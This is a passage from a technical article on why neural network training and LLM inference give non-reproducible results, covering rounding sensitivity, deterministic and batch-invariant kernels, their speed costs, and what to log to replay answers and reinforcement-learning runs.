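| GPU arithmetic in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one bit had almost the same effect as starting from different random weights. In a small language model, one changed bit produced 17.7% disagreement, and all sources of variation together produced 17.4%. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task, where one bit produced 0.30% disagreement and all sources together produced 0.56%.

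In Summers and Dinneen's tests, linear models, which have no hidden layers, stayed extremely close throughout training when they initially differed by one bit, and they gave identical test predictions at the end. A linear model's loss never curves downwards, so with a suitable learning rate nothing amplifies a small difference. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

The sources of randomness probably have such similar effects because any initial difference between two runs can grow, but only up to a limit. This growth takes time. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) repeated part of the work with shorter runs. After one epoch, varying one source of randomness gave 25% to 40% less variation than varying three at once, but after full training the amounts were the same. Differences also grew gradually in an earlier experiment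 in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), runs that differed only in GPU arithmetic had similar scores early on, but by the end the standard deviation of their scores was 12.41% of the mean. Five deterministic runs gave exactly the same scores throughout.

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied how much of the variation between ordinary runs comes from hardware and software, and how much from deliberate randomness such as shuffling. They trained one group of models with fixed seeds but ordinary GPU arithmetic, and another with varying seeds but deterministic arithmetic. For ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, two models in the fixed-seed group disagreed on 14.68% of test images on average, compared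 with 14.89% in the varying-seed group. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 76.60% and 76.61%. Five models per group are too few to give much weight to the small difference in disagreement, but fixing the seeds clearly removed very little of the disagreement. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* reports a similar result, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.02 for fixed seeds and 0.027 for different ones.

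The variation was largest for small groups in the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy for a single category varied up to 23 times as much as overall accuracy. In a test on celebrity photographs where both tooling and seeds varied, accuracy for older people varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. Few of the older people in the training data had the attribute that the model was learning to recognise.

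Zhuang and colleagues also used TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, which execute operations in a fixed order. With fixed seeds, accuracy did not vary between runs. But a TPU's result still depends on the order of its inputs. In one test, every batch contained all 50,000 training pictures, so their order within the batch would not matter in exact arithmetic. When they changed only that order, the trained models still gave different predictions.

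The stage of training at which a difference first appears also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-layer image classifier with deterministic arithmetic, copied it at a chosen step, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and continued training both with identical data and random draws. Without the change, the copies stayed identical. To compare the finished models, the researchers moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the losses at the two ends. A large rise, which they call a barrier, means the runs settled in different low-loss regions.

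Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect about 125 steps into a run of 25,000 (0.5% of training). At the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% of the weights' initial scale produced a barrier. A longer warm-up (the early period in which the learning rate rises) and a wider network with fewer layers both made training more stable. Even together, these changes did not remove the instability at the start.

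Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the two runs does not grow exponentially over training. The simple equation above would predict exponential growth if the curvature were constant and negative, but curvature changes during training, and the approximation only holds while the two runs are close together. They do not establish what causes the actual growth rate. The curves for different sizes of perturbation were nearly indistinguishable, so reducing rounding errors would probably help much less than removing them.

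Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let one source of randomness vary, and still found nearly the full spread in accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the picture of a sensitive start followed by a stable remainder, because Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical afterwards, while Summers and Dinneen let new differences enter throughout the rest of training. The studies also used different measurements, and two models with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual examples. Nondeterministic kernels also add new differences at every step, although very small ones. A replay from a late checkpoint will therefore probably stay closer to the original than one from the start, but it still won't match bit for bit. Fine-tuning may not follow this pattern, since in tests on the language models BERT and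 OLMo, longer pretraining sometimes made later fine-tuning less stable.

### What a fixed order costs

The remedy is to do every addition in a fixed order. A kernel can make the cores take turns, so that core 2 adds its contribution only after core 1. It can also store the cores' contributions separately and add them up afterwards, which takes more memory and an extra operation. Or it can give the whole sum to one core, which may leave other cores idle.

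The PyTorch setting `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects deterministic versions of operations where they exist. If an operation is known to vary and has no deterministic version, the program stops with an error. PyTorch's documentation gives the scatter-add function `index_add_` as an example. Developers can choose warnings instead of errors, but the fast attention kernels then print a warning and keep using nondeterministic methods. A separate setting controls the timing tests that choose between convolution algorithms.

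PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with all these settings. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that such controls also do not remove differences between GPU designs.

How much deterministic mode slows training depends heavily on the model and the chip. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown from deterministic cuDNN at about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues timed 100 training steps and found that deterministic mode took from 101% to 746% of the normal GPU time. On Nvidia's V100, a small classifier called MobileNet needed 101% and the larger VGG-19 needed 185%. The 746% figure came from a six-layer network with large 7-by-7 filters on an older chip, the P100. The same network needed 241% on the V100 and 196% on the T4. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the narrower choice of kernels in deterministic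 mode. They trained on one device at a time, so their figures do not include the extra time needed to fix the order of sums across GPUs.

In FlashAttention-3, a later version of FlashAttention, Qiang and colleagues found that deterministic mode reduced the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Much of the loss comes from waiting. With full attention, every core starts on the same block of queries, so all of them finish at about the same time and have to queue to add their contributions to the same gradient. DASH, the method that Qiang and colleagues propose, starts each core on a different block. With four cores and four query blocks, A to D, the schedule is:

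| Turn | Core 1 | Core 2 | Core 3 | Core 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

No two cores work on the same block in the same turn, so none has to wait. Each block's gradient still receives contributions in a fixed order, which for block A is cores 1, 4, 3 and 2.

Causal attention needs a different schedule because some blocks of keys involve far more work than others. DASH pairs blocks that need more work with blocks that need less, so that all the cores finish together. In a simplified model with many cores, this nearly halves the running time. The gain on actual GPUs was much smaller, and the largest speed-up over FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode in any test was 1.28 times. The model ignores the time that signals between cores take, and for sequences of 16,384 tokens the full-attention schedule was slightly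 slower than the original. In causal attention, the paired schedule sometimes needed more of the GPU's fastest memory than was available, and processing the queries in reverse order worked better.

If the largest loss and the largest speed-up applied to the same case, deterministic attention would reach about 79% of normal throughput ($0.621 \times 1.28$). Attention is only part of the work in a model layer, so the speed-up for a whole layer averaged only about 5%.

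Opinions differ on whether deterministic training is worth the remaining slowdown throughout training. Qiang and colleagues describe it as increasingly standard in industry, but AMD recommends it for debugging and validation and advises against it when speed matters.

### Finding the kernels that still vary

A general deterministic setting may not cover kernels that developers write for one model. AMD encountered this with DeepSeek-V4, a large language model with its own kernels. AMD's engineers trained an eight-layer version twice on artificial data and compared the printed losses. Two parts of the backward pass broke reproducibility even with the usual deterministic settings on. These were the code for hyper-connections, which link the model's layers, and the fast attention kernels, which used atomic additions.

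The other special kernels were reproducible when the engineers enabled them one at a time, but they did not test combinations, so their recommended configuration turns all of them off. It also uses a simple form of attention that stores a score for every pair of tokens, so it fits in memory only for short sequences, and AMD describes it as a tool for checking correctness. The test compares printed losses, and matching losses do not prove that every weight matches. AMD added an automatic check that fails when someone adds a new special kernel to the model and keeps failing until a developer has reviewed the kernel.

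The AI company Poolside found nondeterminism while looking for faulty hardware. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models trained on 6,144 and 2,048 GPUs. In training of this kind, several groups of GPUs hold full copies of the model. Each group processes different data, the groups combine their gradients, and every copy should then receive exactly the same update. Poolside periodically computed a hash, a kind of checksum, of each copy's weights, and different hashes meant that the copies had diverged.

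Some of the mismatches came from the optimizer, Muon. Before each update, Muon runs a series of matrix multiplications, called Newton–Schulz iterations, on its running total of gradients. It also computes sums that set the scale of each matrix. These operations give rounding differences more chances to enter than a simpler optimizer would. Poolside fixed the problem by requiring deterministic algorithms for them. The hashes also exposed a fault in the checkpointing code, which had left one copy of the model with some optimizer settings in 64-bit format while the others used 32-bit. Poolside says such faults would otherwise have shown up as slow drift that is hard to debug.

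Matching hashes across copies of the model within one run do not guarantee that the run can be replayed. If the backward pass of attention adds numbers in a varying order, the resulting differences enter the combined gradient sent to every copy. The copies stay identical to one another, but a second run could produce different weights. A developer can detect this only by running the same steps twice and comparing the hashes between runs.

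## Why the same prompt can give different answers, and how to stop it

A finished model can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Users noticed this with hosted models and when running open models on their own machines with vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. Until September 2025, a common explanation was that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, and rounding makes the total depend on the order in which their results are added. That explanation does hold for some training kernels.

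Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is the wrong explanation for inference. A forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into logits, typically contains no atomic additions. This is partly because a server usually has many separate sums to compute, so each core can take a whole sum, and partly because kernels can split a sum and combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. A server that processes exactly the same batch twice therefore gets exactly the same bits. Two runs of the same prompt can give different results because the rest of the batch differs.

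### How other requests change the sums

A server handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the tokens of the prompt together and stores a key and a value for each one in the KV cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and reuses the stored keys and values. GPUs work more efficiently on several requests at once, so the server combines requests into a batch. Requests can join or leave the batch after each token, so the batch size depends on how many people are using the server.

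*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can affect a sum, using a kernel that adds four numbers for each request on a GPU with two cores. With one request, the kernel splits the numbers between the cores to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, each core has enough work without splitting, so the kernel adds each request's numbers in sequence, $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two orders can round differently, so a request's result may depend on whether the GPU processes it alone or with others.

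Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the same effect on a real GPU. It multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the calculation with that row as the first of 2,048. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because its running totals reach about a billion before the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Both calculations are repeatable, so running the script again gives the same difference.

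The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests always gives the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others, so the answers seem to vary for no reason. The same thing can happen on CPUs and TPUs.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, varied the number and content of neighbouring requests and found that the content never affected the measured request. Some changes in number made no difference either. Batches of 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, probably because the software added values in the same order for both. In prefill, the effect of batch size disappeared for sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens.

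### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch invariance as the remedy, which means that the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others the server processes with it. Operations that treat each number separately generally have this property already. RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention are the three operations that need work, because they contain reductions.

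RMSNorm is the simplest. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and RMSNorm rescales that list to a standard size:

$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the list, $d$ is its length and $w$ is a set of weights. The reduction is the sum of squares. The usual kernel gives each token's list to one core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core works through several lists in turn, and the order of addition within each list stays the same. If there are fewer tokens than cores, a kernel built for speed would split each list among several cores to use the idle ones, which changes the order. The batch-invariant kernel never splits a list. This leaves some cores idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

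In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the table of results into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes every sum in it from start to finish. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 results with tiles of 128 by 128 has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy an H200's 132 cores. In such cases libraries often divide each sum among several cores, a technique called split-K, and whether they do so depends on the batch size. GPUs also have special instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers, and instructions for different block sizes can add in different orders. With a small batch, most of the work done on a large block would be wasted, so libraries switch to a smaller one. Thinking Machines Lab avoided both changes by using the same tile size and instruction for every batch size and not using split-K.

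Its matrix kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger slowdown with the same kernels. For one of the matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, peak speed fell by 63%, from 527 to 194 trillion operations per second. They attribute the gap to the replacement's lack of split-K and of newer GPU features that cuBLAS uses. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the shapes of the matrices and on how much effort has gone into the kernel.

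Attention is harder because each token's result combines values from all the tokens before it, and a server may process those tokens in different portions. The result for token 1,000 should be the same, bit for bit, whether the server reads the token as part of a long prompt or generates it after 999 others.

One difficulty is the boundary between cached and new tokens. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles them separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so it groups the same numbers differently. The fix is to write the new keys and values into the cache first and then run attention over one continuous list.

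Splitting is the other difficulty. In decode, each request has only one new token, so without splitting, a single request with a long history would occupy very few cores for a long time. Unlike the other two kernels, attention can't give up splitting without becoming very slow in such cases. Kernels normally divide the list of keys into as many equal pieces as would fill the GPU, and that number depends on the batch.

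Fixing the number of pieces would not be enough, because the breaks between them can still move. Suppose the server always uses four pieces. When it processes token 1,000 on its own, it divides 1,000 keys into pieces of 250. When it processes token 1,000 together with the next 200 tokens, it divides 1,200 keys into pieces of 300. Token 1,000 still uses only the first 1,000 keys, but the breaks in its sum now come after keys 300, 600 and 900 instead of 250, 500 and 750.

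Thinking Machines Lab therefore fixed the size of each piece and let the number of pieces vary. With pieces of 256 keys, the breaks for token 1,000 come after keys 256, 512 and 768 in both cases. The last piece contains the remaining 232 keys that the token needs, and any later keys don't affect it.

### Testing the fix

To measure the variation, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

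All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They all said that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, but at token 103, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from later differences among the other 992.

With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This strongly supports the explanation, because replacing the kernels removed the variation even though the server could still batch requests as before. The figure of 80 is less informative, since it comes from one prompt and one model and would probably change with the load on the server.

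In a separate speed test on one GPU, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with vLLM's ordinary settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, about 1.6 times as long as the ordinary settings.

Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with ordinary batching, and compared the answers. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, almost no tokens matched at the same position.

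The wording of a response can change while its conclusion stays the same. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding and SGLang's ordinary settings. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's accuracy varied by 0.3 percentage points.

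### Deterministic modes in serving software

In under a year, both vLLM and SGLang offered deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels. These kernels keep batch size from affecting the results by using one conservative method for each operation. According to Xin and colleagues, the modes they tested don't split attention, combine results from several GPUs in a fixed tree, and use one fixed kernel setting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

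Measurements of how much deterministic modes slow inference differ widely. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when all the requests were available from the start. When 12 requests arrived per second, the mode increased the median request time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's deterministic mode reduced throughput by up to 74% on much larger models.

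Xin and colleagues report that the two modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the ordinary settings. The largest slowdowns came from tests in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could process them, so waiting time kept growing. A server with little traffic would probably slow down less.

These modes also don't guarantee identical bits for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran four tests on them, varying the batch, the size of the portions in which the server reads a prompt, the split between prefill and decode, and the reuse of cached tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons, as did SGLang's with one of its two attention kernels. On Google's Gemma3-4B, every configuration of both modes had mismatches in all four tests. When only the batch changed, vLLM's mode with one attention kernel matched in only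 193 of 296 comparisons.

Some mismatches came from a choice made inside that attention kernel. Gemma limits part of its attention to a window of recent tokens. The kernel uses the longest sequence in the batch to check whether it needs to apply this limit, and the result affects how it divides the work. The length of another request can therefore change the order in which the kernel adds numbers. Qin and colleagues don't necessarily consider this a bug, because developers may not have intended deterministic modes to cover such cases. But anyone who relies on a deterministic mode for replay should test it with the model they are using.

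Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, to meet a stricter definition. Under a fixed setup, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling must get bitwise identical logits at every position, regardless of how the server batches, divides or caches the work. Vosti chooses its kernels once, before receiving requests, and reuses cached values only for the same sequence of earlier tokens. Software checks a mathematical proof that scheduling and caching can't change the logits.

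Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected. It covers only repeatability, not whether the output is correct, so an engine that always returned zeros would also meet the definition, as Qin and colleagues point out.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built batch invariance into both training and inference for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on these models, describes two attention kernels for decode. The main kernel gives each sequence to one core. On a GPU with 132 cores, a batch of 140 sequences would fill every core once, then leave 124 cores idle while the last 8 sequences ran. For those 8, a second kernel splits each sequence across several cores, which exchange partial results through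 fast shared memory so that the additions still happen in the main kernel's order.

DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and avoided split-K in most cases. The report calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding negligible but gives no figure. If that is right, much of the slowdown in other systems comes from immature kernels, and a company willing to write new kernels for its own model can avoid most of that slowdown.

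### Keeping the fast kernels

Gond and colleagues object that batch invariance is stricter than repeatability requires. It makes every token use the same order of addition, whatever the batch size, which rules out the methods that make GPUs fast. For a repeatable answer, each token position only has to use the same order on every run. Batch invariance also slows down requests that don't need repeatable answers. In one test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the deterministic kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

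Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them. It relies on a weaker property called position invariance: most ordinary kernels add in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, regardless of where a request sits in it. If the check always has the same shape, its results are repeatable. With a window of four tokens, it works as follows:

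1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with others, which gives a repeatable first token, $T_0$.
2. It generates three more tokens in an ordinary batch and holds them back from the user.
3. It runs $T_0$ and the three candidates through the model again in a batch of fixed shape. This gives the repeatable choice for each of the next four positions.
4. If all three candidates match, the server releases them along with the fourth token from the check. If the second candidate differs, it releases the first candidate and the check's own second token, discards the rest and continues from there.
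5. It replaces the cached keys and values for the accepted tokens with those from the check, since the originals may contain rounding differences even where the tokens match.

Every check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. A longer window makes each check more efficient but leaves more work to redo after a mismatch. The server recomputed 6.81% of tokens with a window of 32 and 46.41% with a window of 256. LLM-42 checks short windows from several requests together, which gives it most of the efficiency of long windows and most of the reduction in recomputed tokens from short ones. In the test with 11 requests, it generated 911 tokens per second, about 2% below the ordinary rate.

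Zhao and colleagues also use position invariance, but they control the shape of the batch from the start. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone, then runs decode in a batch that always has 256 places, filling unused places with dummy tokens. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits large jobs with many requests waiting. With only one active request and more than 64 places in the batch, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode because nearly all the work went into dummy tokens.

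Xin and colleagues return to batch invariance but try to keep more of the fast methods. They observe that many fast kernels are themselves batch-invariant, but the code that selects a kernel and its settings depends on the batch size. Their system, Detent, analyses this code and finds the smallest set of values it must hold constant so that batch size no longer affects the selection. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the code has 8,076 intermediate values and 26 outputs, of which only 3 depend on the batch. Detent then tests different constants on a sample of the expected traffic and keeps the fastest, which usually takes 10 to 20 minutes.

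On Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the ordinary settings. This speed depends on the traffic staying similar. In the worst case, a server handling long documents with constants chosen for short chats took 4.17 times as long as one with the right constants. Detent also needs suitable kernels to choose from, so Xin and colleagues rebuilt the attention kernel with a fixed split size and wrote new kernels for combining results across GPUs.

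In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers, although Detent made all the answers repeatable. When every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 took about 4 to 5 times as long as Detent. For long documents processed offline, LLM-42 was slightly faster when no more than 20% of requests needed repeatable answers.

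This comparison comes from Detent's developers, who had to adapt LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang. One of their checks on the adapted version failed at first because SGLang's own deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast in the new version as in the old one. They revised the check after seeing the results. With improvements that large, any measurement of how much determinism slows inference can go out of date within months.

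### What to record for one answer

An answer can also be replayable without batch-invariant kernels if the operator records the conditions under which the server produced it. Cankaya tested unmodified inference software on several Nvidia GPUs with models from five families. Repeated runs gave bitwise identical results when these conditions matched:

| Condition to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
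| GPU model | Chip designs group and round sums differently, and approximate functions such as exponentials in different ways. |
| Exact weights, in the number format the server uses | Rounding the weights to a more compact format changes the model itself. |
| Division of the model among GPUs, for prefill and for decode | It can change how the server splits sums and combines the parts. |
| Software versions and any custom kernels | An update may select different kernels. |
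| Batch size at each forward pass | It affects which kernels run and how they split their sums. |

Two cards of the same GPU model gave identical results, so the record doesn't need to identify the individual card. The effect of updating software varies. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's basic GPU software, changed nothing on an A100, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the AI model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%.

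Cankaya found one exception to repeatability. Some kernels for models with weights in compact integer formats use atomic additions, and their results varied between runs even under identical conditions. Thinking Machines Lab's claim about forward passes is therefore true of typical kernels but not all. For Qwen 3 8B, switching to another kernel for the same format removed the variation.

Most of the conditions stay fixed while a server is running, but the batch size can change with every token. The record for a 600-token answer must therefore include about 600 batch sizes, which take up almost no space. If the server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the record must also include the stage and length of every request in the batch.

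A server may also cache the keys and values it computes for one request and reuse them for another that begins with the same text. Qin and colleagues found that, with vLLM's ordinary settings, results from cached and freshly computed keys and values matched in only 3 of 14 comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B. To replay an answer that used the cache, an operator would also have to save the cached keys and values or record the conditions of the earlier request.

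Batch-invariant kernels stop batch size from changing the answer, but in a tuned system such as Detent, the answer can still depend on the constants chosen in tuning. In the mathematics test, Detent used different constants at low and high load, so the wording of its answers could differ between the two loads.

Cankaya's list covers only the arithmetic that produces the logits. If the program samples, the record also needs the temperature, any other sampling settings and the seed. The seed is enough only if a request's random numbers don't depend on the other requests in the batch. Suppose one generator serves the whole batch and gives its third number to the request in third place. If another request finishes and this one moves up to second place, it gets the second number instead and may continue with a different word than it would have in third place.

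SGLang offers a sampling method that avoids this. For each candidate token $i$, it computes a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 from the request's seed, turns it into a noise term and adds that to the token's logit $z_i$. It then picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} - \ln(-\ln u_i)\right)$$

Across many seeds, each token is chosen with exactly the same probability as in ordinary sampling at temperature $T$. The same seed and logits always produce the same token. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode as a whole can still give different answers with the same seed. The seeded answers changed in all 20 test cases where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or sampled only from the most likely tokens.

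A person who uses a hosted model can record few of the conditions that affect its answers. They can save their prompt, the settings they chose, the answer and, if the service accepts one, the seed. They usually can't find out which GPU ran the request, which software version it used or whether the weights have changed since last week. They can't see how many other requests were in the batch when the model chose each token. Sending the prompt many more times shows how much the answers vary, but not which conditions produced the original one.

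The provider could easily keep the missing information, and since the content of neighbouring requests has no effect, it could share batch sizes without exposing other customers' text. Cankaya is mainly interested in checking operators who may not be honest, and dependence on batch size can help with that. If an operator secretly runs extra requests, the larger batch may change how the results are rounded, leaving a trace that batch-invariant kernels would remove.

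People who need to replay individual answers can avoid most of these problems by running an open model themselves. They then know the weights, hardware and software, and can turn off prompt caching and send one request at a time, which keeps the batch size at one. This wastes most of the GPU's capacity but requires no special kernels.

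## Replaying models that learn from their own outputs

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so changing one word of an answer can change the model. The model generates answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer is called a rollout, which may also include actions such as searches and other tool calls.

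Pretraining data exists before the run begins, so two pretraining runs that drift apart through rounding still receive the same batches. In reinforcement learning, the batch $b_t$ depends on the weights:

$$b_t = G(w_t,\, x_t,\, s_t,\, e_t)$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the prompts, $s_t$ for the sampling seeds and $e_t$ for everything that comes from outside the model, such as scores and tool results. $G$ includes all the arithmetic of inference. A replay has to reproduce the training step $F$, and either reproduce $G$ or use a stored copy of its output.

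### How one token changes the run

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times, and each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In a simple version of GRPO, a common training method, an answer's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the average for the group. The update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_i A_i\, \nabla \log p(y_i)$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y_i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A difference in one token can spread as follows:

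1. In the original run, four answers are correct. The average is 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5.
2. In the rerun, rounding changes one token in a correct answer, and the rest of that answer goes wrong. The average falls to 0.375. The three correct answers now have an advantage of 0.625 and the five wrong ones −0.375.
3. All eight answers contribute differently to the update, although seven of them have exactly the same text as before.
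4. The new weights differ from the original ones, and the model uses them to answer every later prompt.

### What the log has to hold

| Item | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | They determine what the model answers at each step. |
| Weight version behind each token | The model may receive new weights while a long rollout is still in progress. |
| Sampled tokens, stored as token numbers | Converting them to text and back can divide the text into different tokens. |
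| Probability of each token when the model sampled it | The training program may compute a different value later. |
| Sampling seeds and settings | Generating the same rollout again requires the same random draws. |
| Rewards and judge outputs | They determine the direction and size of each update. |
| Tool results and the state of the environment | The model's next tokens depend on them. |
| Arrival order and any filtering | They determine which rollouts enter which batch. |

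Arrival order matters because many systems keep generating rollouts while they train. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), the trainer builds each batch from the next rollouts to finish, which may come from several versions of the weights. Suppose it uses batches of four, and A, B, C and D finish first in the original run. If a slow tool call delays D in the rerun, E takes its place, and D goes into a later batch and updates different weights.

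Scores can be impossible to regenerate if they come from another company's model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for AI agents, notes that hosted models drift, so sending the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. *TRACER* (2026) fixes the seeds for its own random choices in reinforcement learning but notes that this can't make remote models or live services deterministic. Their responses have to be logged. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise records the output of every model call when replaying agents.

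Tools can also have hidden state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps. With the declared seed, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the original mismatches were harmless differences in the expiry text of login tokens. But in one case, the same call returned the same response but stored different data, because the random generator was in a different state. These were evaluation runs, but reinforcement learning with tools can have the same problem.

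### Storing rollouts or generating them again

If the log contains complete rollouts and rewards, a developer can replay the training without running the tools or the judge. This requires deterministic training but not deterministic inference. If the final weights match, the developer knows that these rollouts and this code produce these weights. A match does not prove that the model wrote the rollouts, because someone could have altered them before the original training.

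Generating the rollouts again checks this missing part, but it requires the weight version that produced each token, the same seeds, the same tool results and deterministic inference. If a new rollout differs from the logged one, the log may be false, or the server may only have rounded numbers differently.

Rollouts take far less space than weights. Suppose each training step uses 512 rollouts of 20,000 tokens each. At 4 bytes per token and another 4 for its probability, they fill about 82 megabytes. One copy of a model with 30 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, fills 60 gigabytes. Storing every rollout but only occasional checkpoints is therefore a sensible compromise. A developer can then replay training from a checkpoint to recover the weights at any step, and use those weights to regenerate a sample of the rollouts.

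Stored rollouts are less useful in a counterfactual replay. If a researcher changes one reward at step 100 and reuses the later rollouts, the changed model continues training on answers that the original model wrote. To see how the run would have gone, the researcher has to generate new rollouts from step 100 onwards. Researchers face the same choice between reusing and regenerating rollouts when they remove experiences from a run. In new rollouts, the model may also send tools queries that never occurred in the original run, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a stored list of responses is then not enough. The researcher needs a rule for calls that have no recorded answer.

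### Two engines with different probabilities

Reinforcement learning systems usually run the same weights in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron recomputes the probability of each token and computes the gradients. The engines use different kernels and may divide the model among GPUs differently, so they round differently.

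*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Where the inference engine produced "that", the training engine gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break. The two engines' probabilities nearly matched for most of the other words.

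The update rule above assumes that the answers came from the same probabilities that it adjusts. Training of this kind is on-policy, and a mismatch between the engines makes it slightly off-policy. The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies a token's contribution by

$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{sample}}}$$

If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the training engine gives it 0.1, the token turns up twice as often as it should, so training gives it half the weight. Systems often cap this weight, which is the training probability divided by the inference probability, because it can be very large for rare tokens.

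Thinking Machines Lab compared three ways of training an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems. It measured the mismatch between the engines using KL divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Method | Divergence between the engines | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Rose sharply around step 318 | Collapsed |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Stable |
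| Bitwise agreement | 0 | Stable |

For the third run, Thinking Machines Lab changed the training code to match its batch-invariant inference kernels bit for bit. The mismatch can evidently do serious damage. But a correction was enough to prevent the collapse, so stable training does not require bitwise agreement. Each method appears to have been run only once.

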